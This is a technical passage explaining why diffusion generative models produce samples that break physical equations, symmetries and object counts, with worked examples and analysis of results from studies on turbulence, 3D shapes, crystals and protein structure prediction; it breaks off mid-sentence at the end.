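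Violations caused by coarse steps should shrink as the sampler takes more steps, and any that remain in the limit should come from learning. But sampling and learning errors can cancel, so more accurate sampling can also make violations worse. Suppose a network trained on the circle places its estimates 0.005 too far out. With a last step from t = 0.1, the shortfall of 0.005 cancels this error, and the samples land on the circle. Finer steps reduce the shortfall, which moves the samples off the circle.

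Adding steps often also lowers the last noise level, where the network may be more or less accurate, and in ancestral sampling it adds more rounds of fresh noise. A cleaner version of the test uses an ODE sampler and varies the last noise level separately from the number of steps. On the circle, halving the last level cuts the shortfall to a quarter but doesn't change the error from a constant bias in the network.

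If finer steps don't reduce the violations, the original steps may still be too coarse for other purposes, because coarse steps can misplace samples along a straight line without moving them off it.

Comparing two solvers for the same ODE can reveal steps that are too coarse, because accurate solvers should agree. The comparison misses any error that both solvers share. For example, Heun's method, which Karras and colleagues recommend, is more accurate than Euler's method but ends with an Euler step. On the circle, the two methods therefore have the same shortfall when they use the same last noise level.

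Comparing an ODE sampler with ancestral sampling is a different test, because the two can respond differently to the same learning error even with very fine steps, as in the earlier example of a denoiser that makes half the required correction. The improvement on Sudoku from 31% to 95% is even harder to interpret, since reprojection does not aim at the same distribution as ancestral sampling. The improvement shows that the network had learned useful information about the rules, but not that coarse steps caused the 64-percentage-point difference.

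Starting the sampler from real examples with added noise can help locate errors. If the samples satisfy the constraint when sampling starts at one noise level but violate it when sampling starts at a higher level, something goes wrong between the two levels. When the constraint is a count, this test can show roughly when the sampler determines the number of objects. At the highest noise level, comparing samples started from noised data with samples started from pure noise isolates the effect of the wrong starting distribution.

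A sampler that starts from a real example at low noise may obey the constraint because the example already determines most of the output, not because the network is accurate at low noise. The same sampler may still fail to repair a mistake made earlier in sampling. The test also can't distinguish errors caused by coarse steps from those caused by a poor network in the noise range where violations arise, unless we repeat it with finer steps. Measuring a residual would make the test more informative about constraints than the FID scores of Ning and colleagues.

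**Comparing training states with sampled states** can show a mismatch between training and use, where the network does well on noised training data but badly on states from its own sampling. But sampled states that already contain violations are harder inputs, as the bouncing balls show, and the comparison doesn't show whether the violations began with an early learning error, a step that was too long, or something else.

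The comparison would be fairer if random errors of similar size were added to real examples, to test whether the network repairs them. If it repairs those but not its own errors, the type of error matters as well as the size. The Sudoku training experiments suggest that type matters, since training on random wrong symbols helped less than training on the network's own mistakes.

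## Why do generated physical fields fail their equations?

Errors too small to see in a generated physical field can produce a large residual in its equation, because the residual is computed from differences between neighbouring values. The size of the errors therefore affects the residual less than how quickly they vary from one pixel to the next.

### How a residual magnifies small errors

Take the Poisson equation, which relates, for example, the shape u of a stretched membrane to the load f on it:

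∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = f.

The left-hand side is the Laplacian of u. On a grid with spacing h, the residual at each pixel is

r = (left + right + above + below − 4·centre)/h² − f.

A 64 × 64 grid over the unit square has h = 1/63, so the formula multiplies differences between pixels by 63² = 3,969. Start with a field that satisfies the equation and add an independent random error to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.001. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The four neighbours and the centre together contribute a variance of (4 + 16)·0.001², so the residual has a standard deviation of

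√20 · 0.001 · 3,969 ≈ 17.7.

If the error is the smooth function 0.001·sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) instead of random, neighbouring pixels have almost the same error. The differences then nearly cancel, and the residual is at most 8π²·0.001 ≈ 0.08.

The fine-grained part of an error can contribute most of the residual even when it is a tiny part of the total error. Suppose the error has a root-mean-square size of 0.001 and 99.99% of its squared size is smooth, in the pattern above. The remaining 0.01% is pixel noise of size 0.00001, which contributes about 0.18 to the residual, while the smooth part contributes about 0.08. The training loss does not reflect this difference because it counts each pixel's error the same whether or not neighbouring pixels share it.

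The magnification depends on how many derivatives the law contains. On the same grid, independent errors of 0.001 have these effects:

| Law | What it constrains | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean | The average of the field | 0.00002 |
| Zero divergence in two dimensions | First derivatives | 0.06 |
| Poisson equation | Second derivatives | 17.7 |

Doubling the number of pixels per side doubles the second figure and quadruples the third, but barely changes the residual of a smooth error. Residuals from grids of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

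A residual also includes the error of the difference formula. The function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy) solves a Poisson equation exactly, but the formula above gives it a residual of up to 0.065. A fair test therefore compares a generated field's residual with that of real fields on the same grid, rather than with zero. Difference formulas can also miss errors. A common estimate of the first derivative, (right − left)/(2h), gives zero for an error that alternates between plus and minus from pixel to pixel.

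Splitting a smooth periodic field into waves and multiplying each by its frequency gives more accurate derivatives. *Physics-informed diffusion models in spectral space* (2026) credits this method for its low residuals. When its model corrects a field during sampling, it also adjusts high-frequency waves more cautiously to avoid amplifying noise.

### Incompressibility in three-dimensional turbulence

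*Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data* (March 2026) tests two linear laws on a difficult data set, 600 snapshots of simulated turbulence in a rotating fluid. The flow must be incompressible, which means zero divergence everywhere, and each velocity component must average to zero over the whole box, so that the fluid has no net momentum. The team reduced the snapshots from a 256 × 256 × 256 grid to 64 points per side by removing the finest waves, which preserves both laws exactly. Each reduced snapshot has three velocity components at 262,144 points, or 786,432 numbers.

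The standard model was a U-Net with attention at its coarsest level, and it generated samples in 2,000 steps of ancestral sampling. It trained for 12 days on four graphics processors, or about 85,000 passes through the data. The team also spent 56 days training the same network first on thin slabs of the flow and then on thicker ones.

Both models violated both laws, but the study does not establish that the violations were large. It plots the distribution of the divergence relative to the size of the three terms that should cancel. Both models deviate from zero more than the simulation does, but the study gives no typical size for the deviation. For the mean momentum, it reports a violation without showing data and compares the models with a simulation whose mean is zero to machine precision, a standard that any approximate method would fail.

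Derivatives cannot explain a non-zero mean. Independent errors of 0.001 at 262,144 points would shift the average by only about 0.000002, so a noticeable shift requires an error common to much of the box.

The models also produced the wrong energy spectrum, which is the distribution of the flow's energy across scales, from large swirls to small ones. The standard model's spectrum differed from the simulation's by amounts that varied with scale. Progressive training reduced these errors, but noticeable errors remained over a broad range of scales.

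Another measure, flatness, reflects how often two points a given distance apart have extremely different velocities. For the part of the flow that varies along the rotation axis, the standard model's flatness was right at large distances and too low at small ones, which suggests that the main problem was fine detail. But with progressive training, the flatness of this part was wrong at all distances.

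These errors remained after training had apparently converged. The standard model's spectrum kept fluctuating during training, so a levelled-off loss did not mean that the samples had stopped changing.

A third model used the same network but corrected its clean estimate at every step, in both training and sampling. The correction splits the estimate into waves, removes the part of each wave's velocity that causes divergence, and sets the mean to zero. The last sampling step outputs a corrected estimate, so the finished samples obey both laws to machine precision. This model also matched the simulation's spectrum and flatness best, after 12 days of training instead of the progressive model's 56. A check for copying would strengthen the result, because a model that reproduced its 600 training snapshots would do well on all these measures.

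### Would better optimisation have been enough?

The team suggests that improvements in optimisation alone cannot remove these failures, because the denoising objective is blind to the constraints. For linear constraints, however, the objective is not blind. Write P(D) for the corrected version of an estimate D. The clean field x_0 obeys the constraints, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

||D − x_0||² = ||P(D) − x_0||² + ||D − P(D)||².

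The last term is the squared size of the part that violates the constraints. Ordinary training therefore already penalises violations, and removing them always lowers the loss. But the loss measures a violation by its size in the field, before derivatives magnify it, so a fine-grained violation adds very little to the loss.

The experiments do not settle the question either, because they used only one network size, one optimiser and one learning rate. Progressive training improved the spectra by changing only how the network trained. The third model's faster convergence is also an improvement in optimisation.

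A variant of the third model makes the team's explanation less certain. In this variant, the team required only that the net flow through every flat cross-section of the box be zero. That fixes 192 of the 786,432 numbers in each field, whereas full incompressibility fixes about a third of them. Yet when the team started the variant and the fully incompressible version from the same random noise, the resulting fields were strongly correlated, even in the part of the flow that is hardest to learn. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting a few large-scale averages, although the team did not report the variant's spectra or divergence.

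As a control, one could apply the correction only to the standard model's finished samples, which would make them incompressible. If their spectra were still wrong, the divergence would probably be a side effect of poor learning rather than its cause.

The team is right in a narrower sense, since we would not expect gradual training to reduce a violation to machine precision.

### Why fine detail may come last

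Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, calculated how quickly a linear denoiser learns different features of its data, treating each noise level separately. They split the data into uncorrelated patterns and found that the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

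In most physical fields, fine patterns have much less variance than coarse ones. In the turbulence data, the energy at frequency k falls roughly as k^(−5/3). The energy at higher frequencies is also spread over more waves, so the variance of each wave falls roughly as k^(−11/3). The frequency rises eightfold from the scale at which the simulation injects energy to the finest scale it retains. The variance of each wave therefore falls by a factor of about 2,000, and the finest waves would take about 2,000 times as long to learn as those at the injection scale.

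The same theory applies to violations of a linear constraint. A pattern that breaks the constraint never occurs in the data, so its variance is zero and the ideal denoiser removes it completely. Suppose the denoiser starts out returning its input unchanged. After training for a time s with learning rate η, the fraction of the forbidden pattern that it still lets through at noise level t is

exp(−2·η·s·t²).

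Learning to remove the pattern is therefore 10,000 times slower at t = 0.01 than at t = 1. At the turbulence model's lowest noise level, about 0.001, learning would be a million times slower than at t = 1. Setting the variance to zero in Wang and Pehlevan's formula for the final samples gives a typical violation proportional to 1/√s, so halving the violation would take four times as much training, while the loss would hardly change. In this simplified setting, more training always reduces the violation, but so slowly that learning could appear to have stopped.

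How well this describes real models is uncertain. In experiments by Wang and Pehlevan, the rule held for a U-Net built from fully connected layers, but convolutional U-Nets learned many scales almost at once. The turbulence model is convolutional, so the rule may not apply to it. Real networks also share weights across noise levels, so what they learn at high noise could help at low noise.

Direct evidence from generated fields is limited. *Particle-Guided Diffusion Models for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports that errors in reconstructed fields tend to be largest near high-frequency detail, most clearly for a fluid in a bounded domain. However, the plots show single examples. Fine detail is also the hardest part of a field to infer from noisy observations, so this pattern may not come from how the network learned.

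### A nonlinear equation that 14% of samples satisfied

As of October 2026, the clearest figures on models that fail despite training on valid data come from Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*. They studied the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a nonlinear equation with chaotic solutions that researchers have used to describe unstable flame fronts. Each example is a patch of 64 positions by 64 moments. The paper does not give the number of training patches, so it is harder to judge whether a lack of data contributed to the failure.

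To compute the residual, the team advanced each generated moment one step with a numerical solver, then averaged the absolute difference between the result and the next generated moment over the patch. The same solver produced all the training patches, so their residual was zero. A sample passed if its residual was below 0.033.

| Training | Samples that passed | Average residual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 14.19% | 0.0409 |
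| Constrained training | 97.74% | 0.0235 |

These figures are averages over ten trials with 2,000 samples each. The pass rates exaggerate the difference, because the average residual fell by only 43%. Ordinary samples typically missed the limit by a modest amount. If their residuals follow a bell curve, about 89% of them would have passed with a limit of 0.05.

This residual compares field values directly, so the failure does not come from dividing by a small grid spacing. The equation also damps short waves, so one solver step tends to shrink fine-grained errors in its starting values. The residual is therefore probably about as large as the errors in the field.

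Constrained training nevertheless seems to have improved fine detail. Huan and colleagues compared histograms of derivatives in generated and real patches. The error fell from 0.0453 to 0.0269 for the histogram that includes the second derivative in space, but rose from 0.0087 to 0.0107 for the one that pairs the first derivatives in space and time.

The experiment also shows that the original network could represent a much more accurate solution than ordinary training had found. Constrained training started from the ordinary model and kept the same network, using a second network to predict which samples would pass. But constrained training also had extra information, because it used the solver's checks of which generated samples were valid.

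In a second experiment, the team blurred the training patches slightly by replacing every ninth position with the average of its neighbours. Only 39.47% of these patches had residuals below a new limit of 0.05. A model trained only on those patches still produced valid samples just 33.24% of the time. The filtering also shrank the training set, which may partly explain the low rate.

### Are linear laws easier to learn?

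A conference presentation of *PCFM* (2025), a method for enforcing constraints in flow matching, calls equations with linear constraints "easy" to learn and those with nonlinear constraints "harder". There are two good reasons to expect this.

First, the ideal denoiser returns averages, which satisfy linear laws but generally not nonlinear ones. *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation* (2025) calls this mismatch Jensen's gap.

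Second, a nonlinear equation magnifies the same error more in some fields than in others. Bien, Darouich and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models*, express the residual near a valid field x_0 as

r(x) ≈ J(x_0)·(x − x_0),

where J(x_0) is a matrix that records how strongly the residual responds to a change in each value. For the linear advection equation, which moves a pattern along at constant speed, J is the same for every field. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms shocks, it depends on the field. If u is the velocity, ν the viscosity and e a small error in u, the residual is approximately

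∂e/∂t + u·∂e/∂x + e·∂u/∂x − ν·∂²e/∂x².

The third term multiplies the error by the slope of the velocity. At a shock this slope is very steep, so even an error that neighbouring pixels share can produce a large residual.

The turbulence study shows that a linear law can still be hard to satisfy. The difficulty also depends on how many derivatives the law contains. A fixed total and zero divergence are both linear, but on the 64 × 64 grid, independent pixel errors produce a residual about 4,000 times as large for zero divergence as for a fixed total.

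### Do ordinary models ever satisfy the equations well?

In *Physics-aligned Schrödinger Bridge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2024) report very small residuals for one nonlinear system. They used a relative of diffusion that starts from a coarse measurement of a field, rather than pure noise, and fills in the detail. They tested it on a reaction–diffusion system, in which two chemicals spread and react, and on a turbulent two-dimensional flow. For each, they compared an ordinary model with one trained further to reduce the equation residual.

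| System and method | Relative error in the field | Normalised equation residual |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow, interpolation | 0.538 | 14.0 |
| Turbulent flow, ordinary model | 0.077 | 0.799 |
| Turbulent flow, further training | 0.081 | 0.240 |
| Reaction–diffusion, interpolation | 0.282 | 0.000037 |
| Reaction–diffusion, ordinary model | 0.107 | 0.0000016 |
| Reaction–diffusion, further training | 0.100 | 0.00000009 |

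The ordinary model's tiny residual of 0.0000016 for the reaction–diffusion equation mostly reflects the scale of residuals in that system. Simple interpolation, which uses no chemistry, also had a tiny residual there. The ordinary model reduced interpolation's residual by a factor of about 23 for the chemicals and 17 for the turbulent flow, so it may have learned the two equations about equally well.

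The turbulent flow also shows that a more accurate field can have a larger residual. The ordinary model was slightly closer to the true field than the model with further training, but its residual was more than three times as large.

An ordinary model can also satisfy an equation better than one trained with a residual penalty if the penalty uses the wrong equation. Yeom-Song and colleagues found this for flow through porous rock when they deliberately introduced errors into the equation.

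Ordinary models are more likely to satisfy inequality constraints than equations, because inequalities tolerate small errors. In a simpler test by Huan and colleagues, the data were points inside a ball of radius 1. Ordinary flow matching placed 97.6% of its samples inside the ball in eight dimensions and 90.9% in twenty.

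## Why do samples lose the symmetries of the data?

In some data sets, every example is symmetric. A chair looks the same in a mirror, and certain rotations of a crystal move its atoms onto one another's positions. A model that generates even one lopsided chair has violated the constraint. In other data sets, such as the earlier example of molecules that appear in every orientation equally often, only the distribution is symmetric, so a violation can be detected only in a large batch of samples.

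Models can lose either kind of symmetry because an ordinary network has no built-in relation between its outputs for an object and for the object's mirror image. It has to learn that relation from a finite number of noisy examples.

### Why an exact model preserves a symmetric distribution

Let R be a rotation, a reflection or a swap of coordinates, and suppose that R·x_0 has the same distribution as x_0. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so applying R to the noise doesn't change its distribution either. The pair (R·x_0, R·x_t) therefore has the same joint distribution as (x_0, x_t), and the ideal denoiser satisfies

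D(R·x, t) = E[x_0 | x_t = R·x] = E[R·x_0 | R·x_t = R·x] = R·D(x, t).

In other words, it is equivariant: rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

An Euler step is a weighted average of x and D(x, t), so it is equivariant too, and so is a whole run of the sampler. If the run turns starting noise x_T into a sample G(x_T), then G(R·x_T) = R·G(x_T). Since x_T and R·x_T have the same distribution, so do G(x_T) and R·G(x_T), which means the output distribution is symmetric. Ancestral sampling also preserves the symmetry, because the noise it adds has no preferred direction.

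The argument about the sampler holds for any equivariant denoiser, however inaccurate, and for steps of any size. An equivariant network that generates bad molecules generates them equally often in every orientation. If a model favours some orientations, the cause must be the network or the starting noise, not the step size.

Lu, Szabados and Yu (2024) prove in *Structure Preserving Diffusion Models* that a smooth, positive density is symmetric if and only if its score is equivariant. They also show that, to preserve symmetry, the noising process must not favour a direction. In one of their examples, the process pushes every point towards +1, which immediately destroys the mirror symmetry of the data.

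Samples from an ordinary network lose the data's symmetries because its denoiser is not equivariant. A fully connected layer has separate weights for the left and right halves of a picture. A convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position, but its filter for edges that slant left need not mirror its filter for edges that slant right. The weights start random, so any equivariance has to come from training.

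### How a finite training set creates a preference

Suppose the data have two interchangeable coordinates, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In a training set of 1,000 examples, each measured variance has a standard deviation of √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.045, so the two typically differ by about 0.06. Say they are 1.03 and 0.97. The best linear denoiser for this training set multiplies a coordinate with measured variance v by

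v/(v + t²),

which gives 0.507 for one coordinate and 0.492 for the other at t = 1. An exact ODE sampler then generates samples with variances of 1.03 and 0.97. Longer training doesn't help, because this denoiser already minimises the loss on the training set. The bias is also hard to notice, since it takes about 4,400 samples for a difference of 0.06 to reach two standard errors.

Adding a copy of every example with its coordinates swapped would make the measured variances equal. This is data augmentation, and for a swap or a reflection it only doubles the training set. For rotations, no finite set of copies includes every orientation, so practitioners usually apply a new random rotation each time they train on an example.

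*Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to many dimensions. Its model estimates the score as W·x, where W is a matrix. If the data have the same variance in every direction, the correct W is a multiple of the identity matrix, and rotations leave it unchanged. The paper measures how much the learned W changes on average under random rotations, and traces the asymmetry to three sources.

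- **Random starting weights** cause an asymmetry that fades exponentially during training, provided there are at least as many training draws as dimensions. With fewer draws, some directions contain no data, and the starting weights there never change.
- **Noise in the training target** causes a lasting asymmetry. The target is (x_0 − x_t)/t², which equals the true score only on average. With a finite number of draws the deviations don't cancel, so an error remains however long training lasts.
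- **Too few draws to estimate the covariance** of the data also cause a lasting asymmetry. Without regularisation, this happens only when there are fewer draws than dimensions.

With more draws than dimensions, unlimited training and no regularisation, only the error from target noise remains. If v is the variance of the noisy data and γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of draws, its average squared size is

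(1/t² − 1/v) · γ/(v·(1 − γ)).

For clean data of variance 1 at t = 1, v is 2. The asymmetric part of W is then about 10% as large as the symmetric part with 100 draws per dimension, and about 33% as large with ten.

These figures probably overstate the problem for real training, because the analysis pairs each clean example with a single, fixed noise sample. Ordinary training repeatedly adds new noise to the same examples. With unlimited noise for each example, the calculated asymmetry falls by roughly half, from 10% to 5% for 100 examples per dimension. The remaining asymmetry comes from the finite number of clean examples. Repeated noise also reaches every direction, so the effect of the starting weights should eventually fade.

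In the analysis, a rotational symmetry involving only some of the dimensions is slightly harder to learn than one involving all of them. The analysis covers only linear models of Gaussian data at a single noise level, and it doesn't follow the errors through sampling.

### Lopsided airplanes and chairs

An equivariant network can still produce asymmetric objects. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged is equivariant under every rotation and reflection, but when given noise, it outputs only noise. Equivariance makes a lopsided chair and its mirror image equally likely, but it doesn't make either chair more symmetric.

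In *Symmetry Matters*, Caytuiro and Sipiran (2025) measured the symmetry of single objects from eight 3D generators. The training data came from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in which most airplanes, cars and chairs are roughly mirror-symmetric. Each generated object was a cloud of 2,048 points. They reflected each cloud across the plane between left and right, then measured the squared distance from each original point to the nearest reflected point, and from each reflected point to the nearest original point. The score is the sum of the averages for the two directions, divided by the squared diagonal of the object's bounding box. A cloud identical to its reflection scores zero.

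They then made a mirrored data set by combining each training object with its reflection, and retrained all eight generators on it. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 1,000, first for the generators trained on the original objects and then for those trained on the mirrored ones.

| Model | Airplanes | Cars | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 10.1 → 9.4 | 21.9 → 19.8 | 19.0 → 17.2 |
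| DPM | 15.6 → 15.8 | 30.2 → 31.1 | 28.0 → 28.9 |
| PVD | 15.5 → 15.5 | 29.7 → 29.6 | 27.8 → 27.5 |
| LION | 14.2 → 15.1 | 29.0 → 29.1 | 27.1 → 26.9 |
| DiT-3D | 26.2 → 24.7 | 30.1 → 21.8 | 25.9 → 17.6 |
| XCube | 10.6 → 15.2 | 20.9 → 25.7 | 19.0 → 25.7 |
| SLIDE 3D | 12.3 → 119.0 | 21.1 → 49.5 | 21.1 → 62.4 |
| SPVD-S | 28.9 → 18.8 | 28.8 → 31.5 | 28.7 → 30.1 |
| SPVD-L | 28.3 → 15.8 | 27.6 → 31.0 | 29.2 → 32.3 |

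Retraining barely changed DPM, PVD and LION. It clearly helped DiT-3D on cars and chairs and both SPVD models on airplanes. SLIDE 3D became so much worse that its retraining may have failed.

Mirroring the training objects lowered their scores by only 7% to 10%. Even a mirrored object scores above zero, because the score compares a limited number of points, and after resampling these no longer have exact partners on the other side. Most of a real object's score therefore seems to reflect where the points happen to fall rather than its shape. The experiment does show that slight asymmetries in the original objects cannot explain the gap in scores between real and generated objects.

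Uneven spacing of the points may explain part of that gap. Before retraining, XCube's scores were closest to those of the real objects, and the team had thinned its output to evenly spread points. But the shapes themselves also appear to be asymmetric. The pictures show missing and deformed parts, and the team reports that one side of a generated object often had considerably more points than the other. If 2,048 points fell on either side at random, the split would usually be within about 45 points of even.

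Training on mirrored data also doesn't force a network to compare the two sides. At low noise, a denoiser can estimate roughly where the points of an airplane's left wing belong from that wing alone, so it loses little accuracy by ignoring the right wing. The same is true in the earlier example of two patches whose lengths add up to 1.

Caytuiro and Sipiran also reflected the starting noise and compared the object it produced with the one from the original noise. The difference was never zero, and they concluded that the denoising process does not respect reflection. But their formula compares the two objects without reflecting one of them back, so even a perfectly equivariant model would fail this test whenever its objects were slightly lopsided or their points didn't match up.

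Their remedy was to train the generators on half-objects and reflect each generated half to complete it. This makes the objects symmetric by construction, often more so than the real ones. To measure realism, the team used a test that classifies each object as real or generated based on its nearest neighbour, where 50% accuracy means that the two kinds are indistinguishable. For airplanes, realism improved with DiT-3D, as accuracy fell from 99% to 83%, but worsened with PVD, as accuracy rose from 79% to 96%. Reflecting half of a finished sample from an ordinary model is simpler, but it copies any defects in that half.

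### Crystals with too little symmetry

Symmetry loss is easier to measure in crystals because software can classify their symmetry. A crystal repeats a small unit cell of atoms, and every crystal belongs to one of 230 space groups according to which other operations, such as rotations and reflections, leave it unchanged. Crystals in the group P1 have no symmetry except the repetition. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) says that generators that place every atom separately are known to produce too many P1 crystals, in some cases nearly half of their samples.

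The share depends on whether samples are classified before or after relaxation, a simulation that moves the atoms to a nearby arrangement with lower energy. *GEODE* (2026) gives figures for raw samples, with a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms in the atoms' positions, and *DynaCrys* (2026) for relaxed ones. MP-20 and Alex-MP-20 are collections of known or simulated crystals.

| Training data and stage | Source of the crystals | Share in P1 |
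|---|---|---|
| Alex-MP-20, raw | Training data | 1.2% |
| | GEODE | 0.9% |
| | MatterGen | 40.0% |
| | Chemeleon 2 | 99.5% |
| MP-20, raw | GEODE | 1.7% |
| | MatterGen | 82% |
| MP-20, relaxed | DynaCrys | 5.5% |
| | MatterGen | 20.3% |
| | DiffCSP | 30.8% |
| | FlowMM | 34.0% |

MatterGen's share on MP-20 is 82% before relaxation and 20% after it. These figures come from two studies that used different samples and perhaps different tolerances, but such a large drop suggests that most of its raw crystals lack a symmetry only because their atoms are slightly out of place. Exact symmetry is an equality constraint, like the physical equations, so any small random error breaks it.

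Disorder explains some P1 crystals that small position errors do not. In a disordered crystal, two elements share equivalent sites at random, so the structure is symmetric only on average. A generator has to choose one element for each site, which can destroy the symmetry even if every atom is in the right place. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees* traces one P1 crystal from DiffCSP back to a known disordered crystal with a highly symmetric cubic structure.

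GEODE avoids the small errors by choosing a symmetry template first and then generating a crystal that fits it. Of 10,000 samples, 98.4% had exactly the space group of their template, and the rest had a more symmetric one. But a model can choose a symmetry that doesn't suit the atoms. *Orbitol* (2026), which also builds the symmetry in, reports that only 74.7% of attempts produced a crystal that still had the requested space group after relaxation.

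Symmetric samples can also have the wrong distribution. According to *Orbitol*, PLaID++ kept its declared group slightly more often, in 76.6% of attempts, but concentrated on a few groups that tend to survive relaxation. DiffCSP++ and SymmCD draw their space groups from the training data (*Symmetry-Breaking De Novo Crystal Generation via Markovian Jump Diffusion*, 2026), so a good match to the data can be partly automatic. *MiAD* (2025) cautions that matching the distribution of space groups does not by itself make a generator better at inventing new materials.

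### Molecules with the wrong handedness

Sometimes the data require a particular asymmetry. A carbon atom with four different groups attached has two possible arrangements, which are mirror images like a left and a right hand. Living cells build proteins almost entirely from the L form of amino acids, while some drugs also contain the mirror-image D form. A reflection-equivariant network whose input contains no information about handedness would produce both forms equally often.

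AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, predicts the 3D structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. Its predictions sometimes have the wrong handedness, even though the input specifies the right one. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* says that the original AlphaFold 3 publication reported this error in 4.4% of cases, without a breakdown by type of molecule. The figure comes from the PoseBusters benchmark, according to the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*.

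AlphaFold 3 does worse on unusual molecules. *HighRes_Builder* tested it on amino acids outside the standard set and found that it produced the right handedness only about 64% of the time. The model consistently turned D forms into L forms, even when the input features were correct. A model that always produces the L form is right as often as that form occurs in the test, so a low error rate on ordinary proteins, which rarely contain D forms, is little evidence that it uses the handedness in its input.

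The sampler may also be unable to correct an early mistake. The average of the two mirror-image arrangements is flat, so the ideal estimate is nearly flat while the handedness is unclear. Once the sampler settles on one arrangement, it can reach the other only by moving atoms back through the flat arrangement. This resembles the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, although nobody seems to have tested whether it happens in AlphaFold 3.

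*Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduces a related model, RF3, whose network receives information at every denoising step about how to correct the handedness. The team also reversed the handedness in 2% of the training examples so the network could not rely on the usual form. RF3 gave the correct handedness to 88% of the relevant atoms in bound molecules, compared with 84% for AlphaFold 3 and 76% for another successor, Boltz-2. RF3 scored 86% on ring-shaped peptides that mix L and D forms, compared with 70% for AlphaFold 3.

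Boltz-1x, which enforces handedness during sampling, scored 100% on the same peptides. However, its average error in backbone position was 2.24 ångströms, against 1.74 for RF3 and 1.88 for AlphaFold 3. In *PoseX* (2025), Boltz-1x was also the only one of four models without handedness errors, but that comparison covered just two complexes.

Handedness errors add to the training loss only through the displacement of a few atoms. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the diffusion objectives of AlphaFold 3 and similar models have almost no terms that specifically penalise physically invalid structures.

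### Three ways to build in a symmetric distribution

For molecules without a preferred orientation, randomly rotating each finished sample makes all orientations equally likely, whatever network produced the sample. The main reason to build rotational symmetry into the model is therefore that it may help the network learn.

**Equivariant networks** restrict every layer so that the whole network is equivariant. They don't have to learn each orientation separately, but the restricted layers tend to be slow.

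**Symmetrisation** makes an ordinary network equivariant without changing the network itself. For a reflection R, this means running the network on both x and R·x, reflecting the second output back and averaging the two. On symmetric data, the averaged denoiser never has a larger expected squared error than the original. Lu, Szabados and Yu use this approach for small sets of rotations and reflections. It gives about the same image quality as a standard model, but sampling takes more computation. Their other method, which ties the network's weights together, takes less computation but reduces quality.

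Averaging over every possible rotation is impossible, so *SYMDIFF* (Zhang, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, 2024) uses a single random one at each sampling step. It rotates the state, applies the network and rotates the result back. If the input is rotated, the distribution of outputs rotates with it. In the best version, a second network learns which rotations to choose.

They tested the method on QM9, a data set of small molecules, by measuring the share of generated molecules in which every atom has a plausible number of bonds.

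| Model | Parameters | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant network | 5.4 million | 82.0% |
| Larger equivariant network | 12.4 million | 85.7% |
| Ordinary transformer | 29 million | 81.0% |
| Same, with random rotations in training | 29 million | 85.9% |
| Same, with random rotations in sampling too | 29 million | 85.5% |
| With learned rotations | 31.2 million | 87.5% |
| Smaller version with learned rotations | 13.5 million | 71.3% |
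| Real molecules | | 95.2% |

At a similar size, the equivariant network scored 85.7% and the symmetrised one 71.3%. But one pass through the data took 161 seconds with the equivariant network and only 27 seconds with the symmetrised model of 31.2 million parameters. Symmetrisation here allows a larger network for the same computing time. Exact symmetry during sampling made almost no difference on its own (85.5%, against 85.9% with ordinary augmentation), though this measure doesn't test whether the model favours some orientations.

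**Canonicalisation** removes the symmetry before training. In *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) put each molecule into a standard pose and number its atoms in a standard order. They train an unrestricted network on these versions, then randomly rotate each generated molecule and reorder its atoms to restore the symmetry.

They argue that strict equivariance limits the functions a network can represent. For instance, a network that ignores the order of the atoms must treat two atoms with identical surroundings alike, whereas a network that receives numbered atoms can tell them apart. However, the ideal denoiser for a symmetric distribution is equivariant, so requiring equivariance doesn't rule it out. The limitation arises because practical equivariant networks either can't represent every equivariant function or need more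 computation to do so.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that using a standard pose removes a source of variance in the training targets for flow matching. Without one, a noisy molecule could have come from several orientations, and the network has to predict an average over all of them. Removing this variance lowers the smallest achievable loss, which doesn't by itself bring a network closer to its ideal, but it also makes the targets less noisy and probably easier to learn.

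Their experiments offer limited support for the argument about rotations, because the main results standardise only the order of the atoms. On a data set of larger, drug-like molecules, standardising the order raised the share of stable molecules from 97.3% to 98.1% and the share of chemically valid ones from 93.9% to 95.0%. A new architecture brought these figures to 98.4% and 95.9%. On QM9, stability was already above 99.5% and barely changed.

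Canonicalisation is also ambiguous for symmetric molecules, because several poses fit the standard equally well. No rule for choosing a standard pose or order can be continuous everywhere, so for some molecules a tiny movement of one atom abruptly changes the pose or the numbering. During sampling there is no finished molecule from which to calculate the order, so Zhou and colleagues add small errors to the numbering in training and, in some versions of the model, re-estimate it as the molecule takes shape.

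## Why do generated images contain the wrong number of objects?

A denoiser estimates pixels, and the number of objects in a sample depends on how many faint shapes in the noise develop into finished objects. To get a fixed count right, the network has to develop or remove each shape based on all the others, including those on the far side of the image.

### How two faint objects can both survive

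Suppose every training picture contains exactly one object, equally likely to be at place A or place B. Describe each place by a single number, 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. The ideal denoiser's estimate for A is

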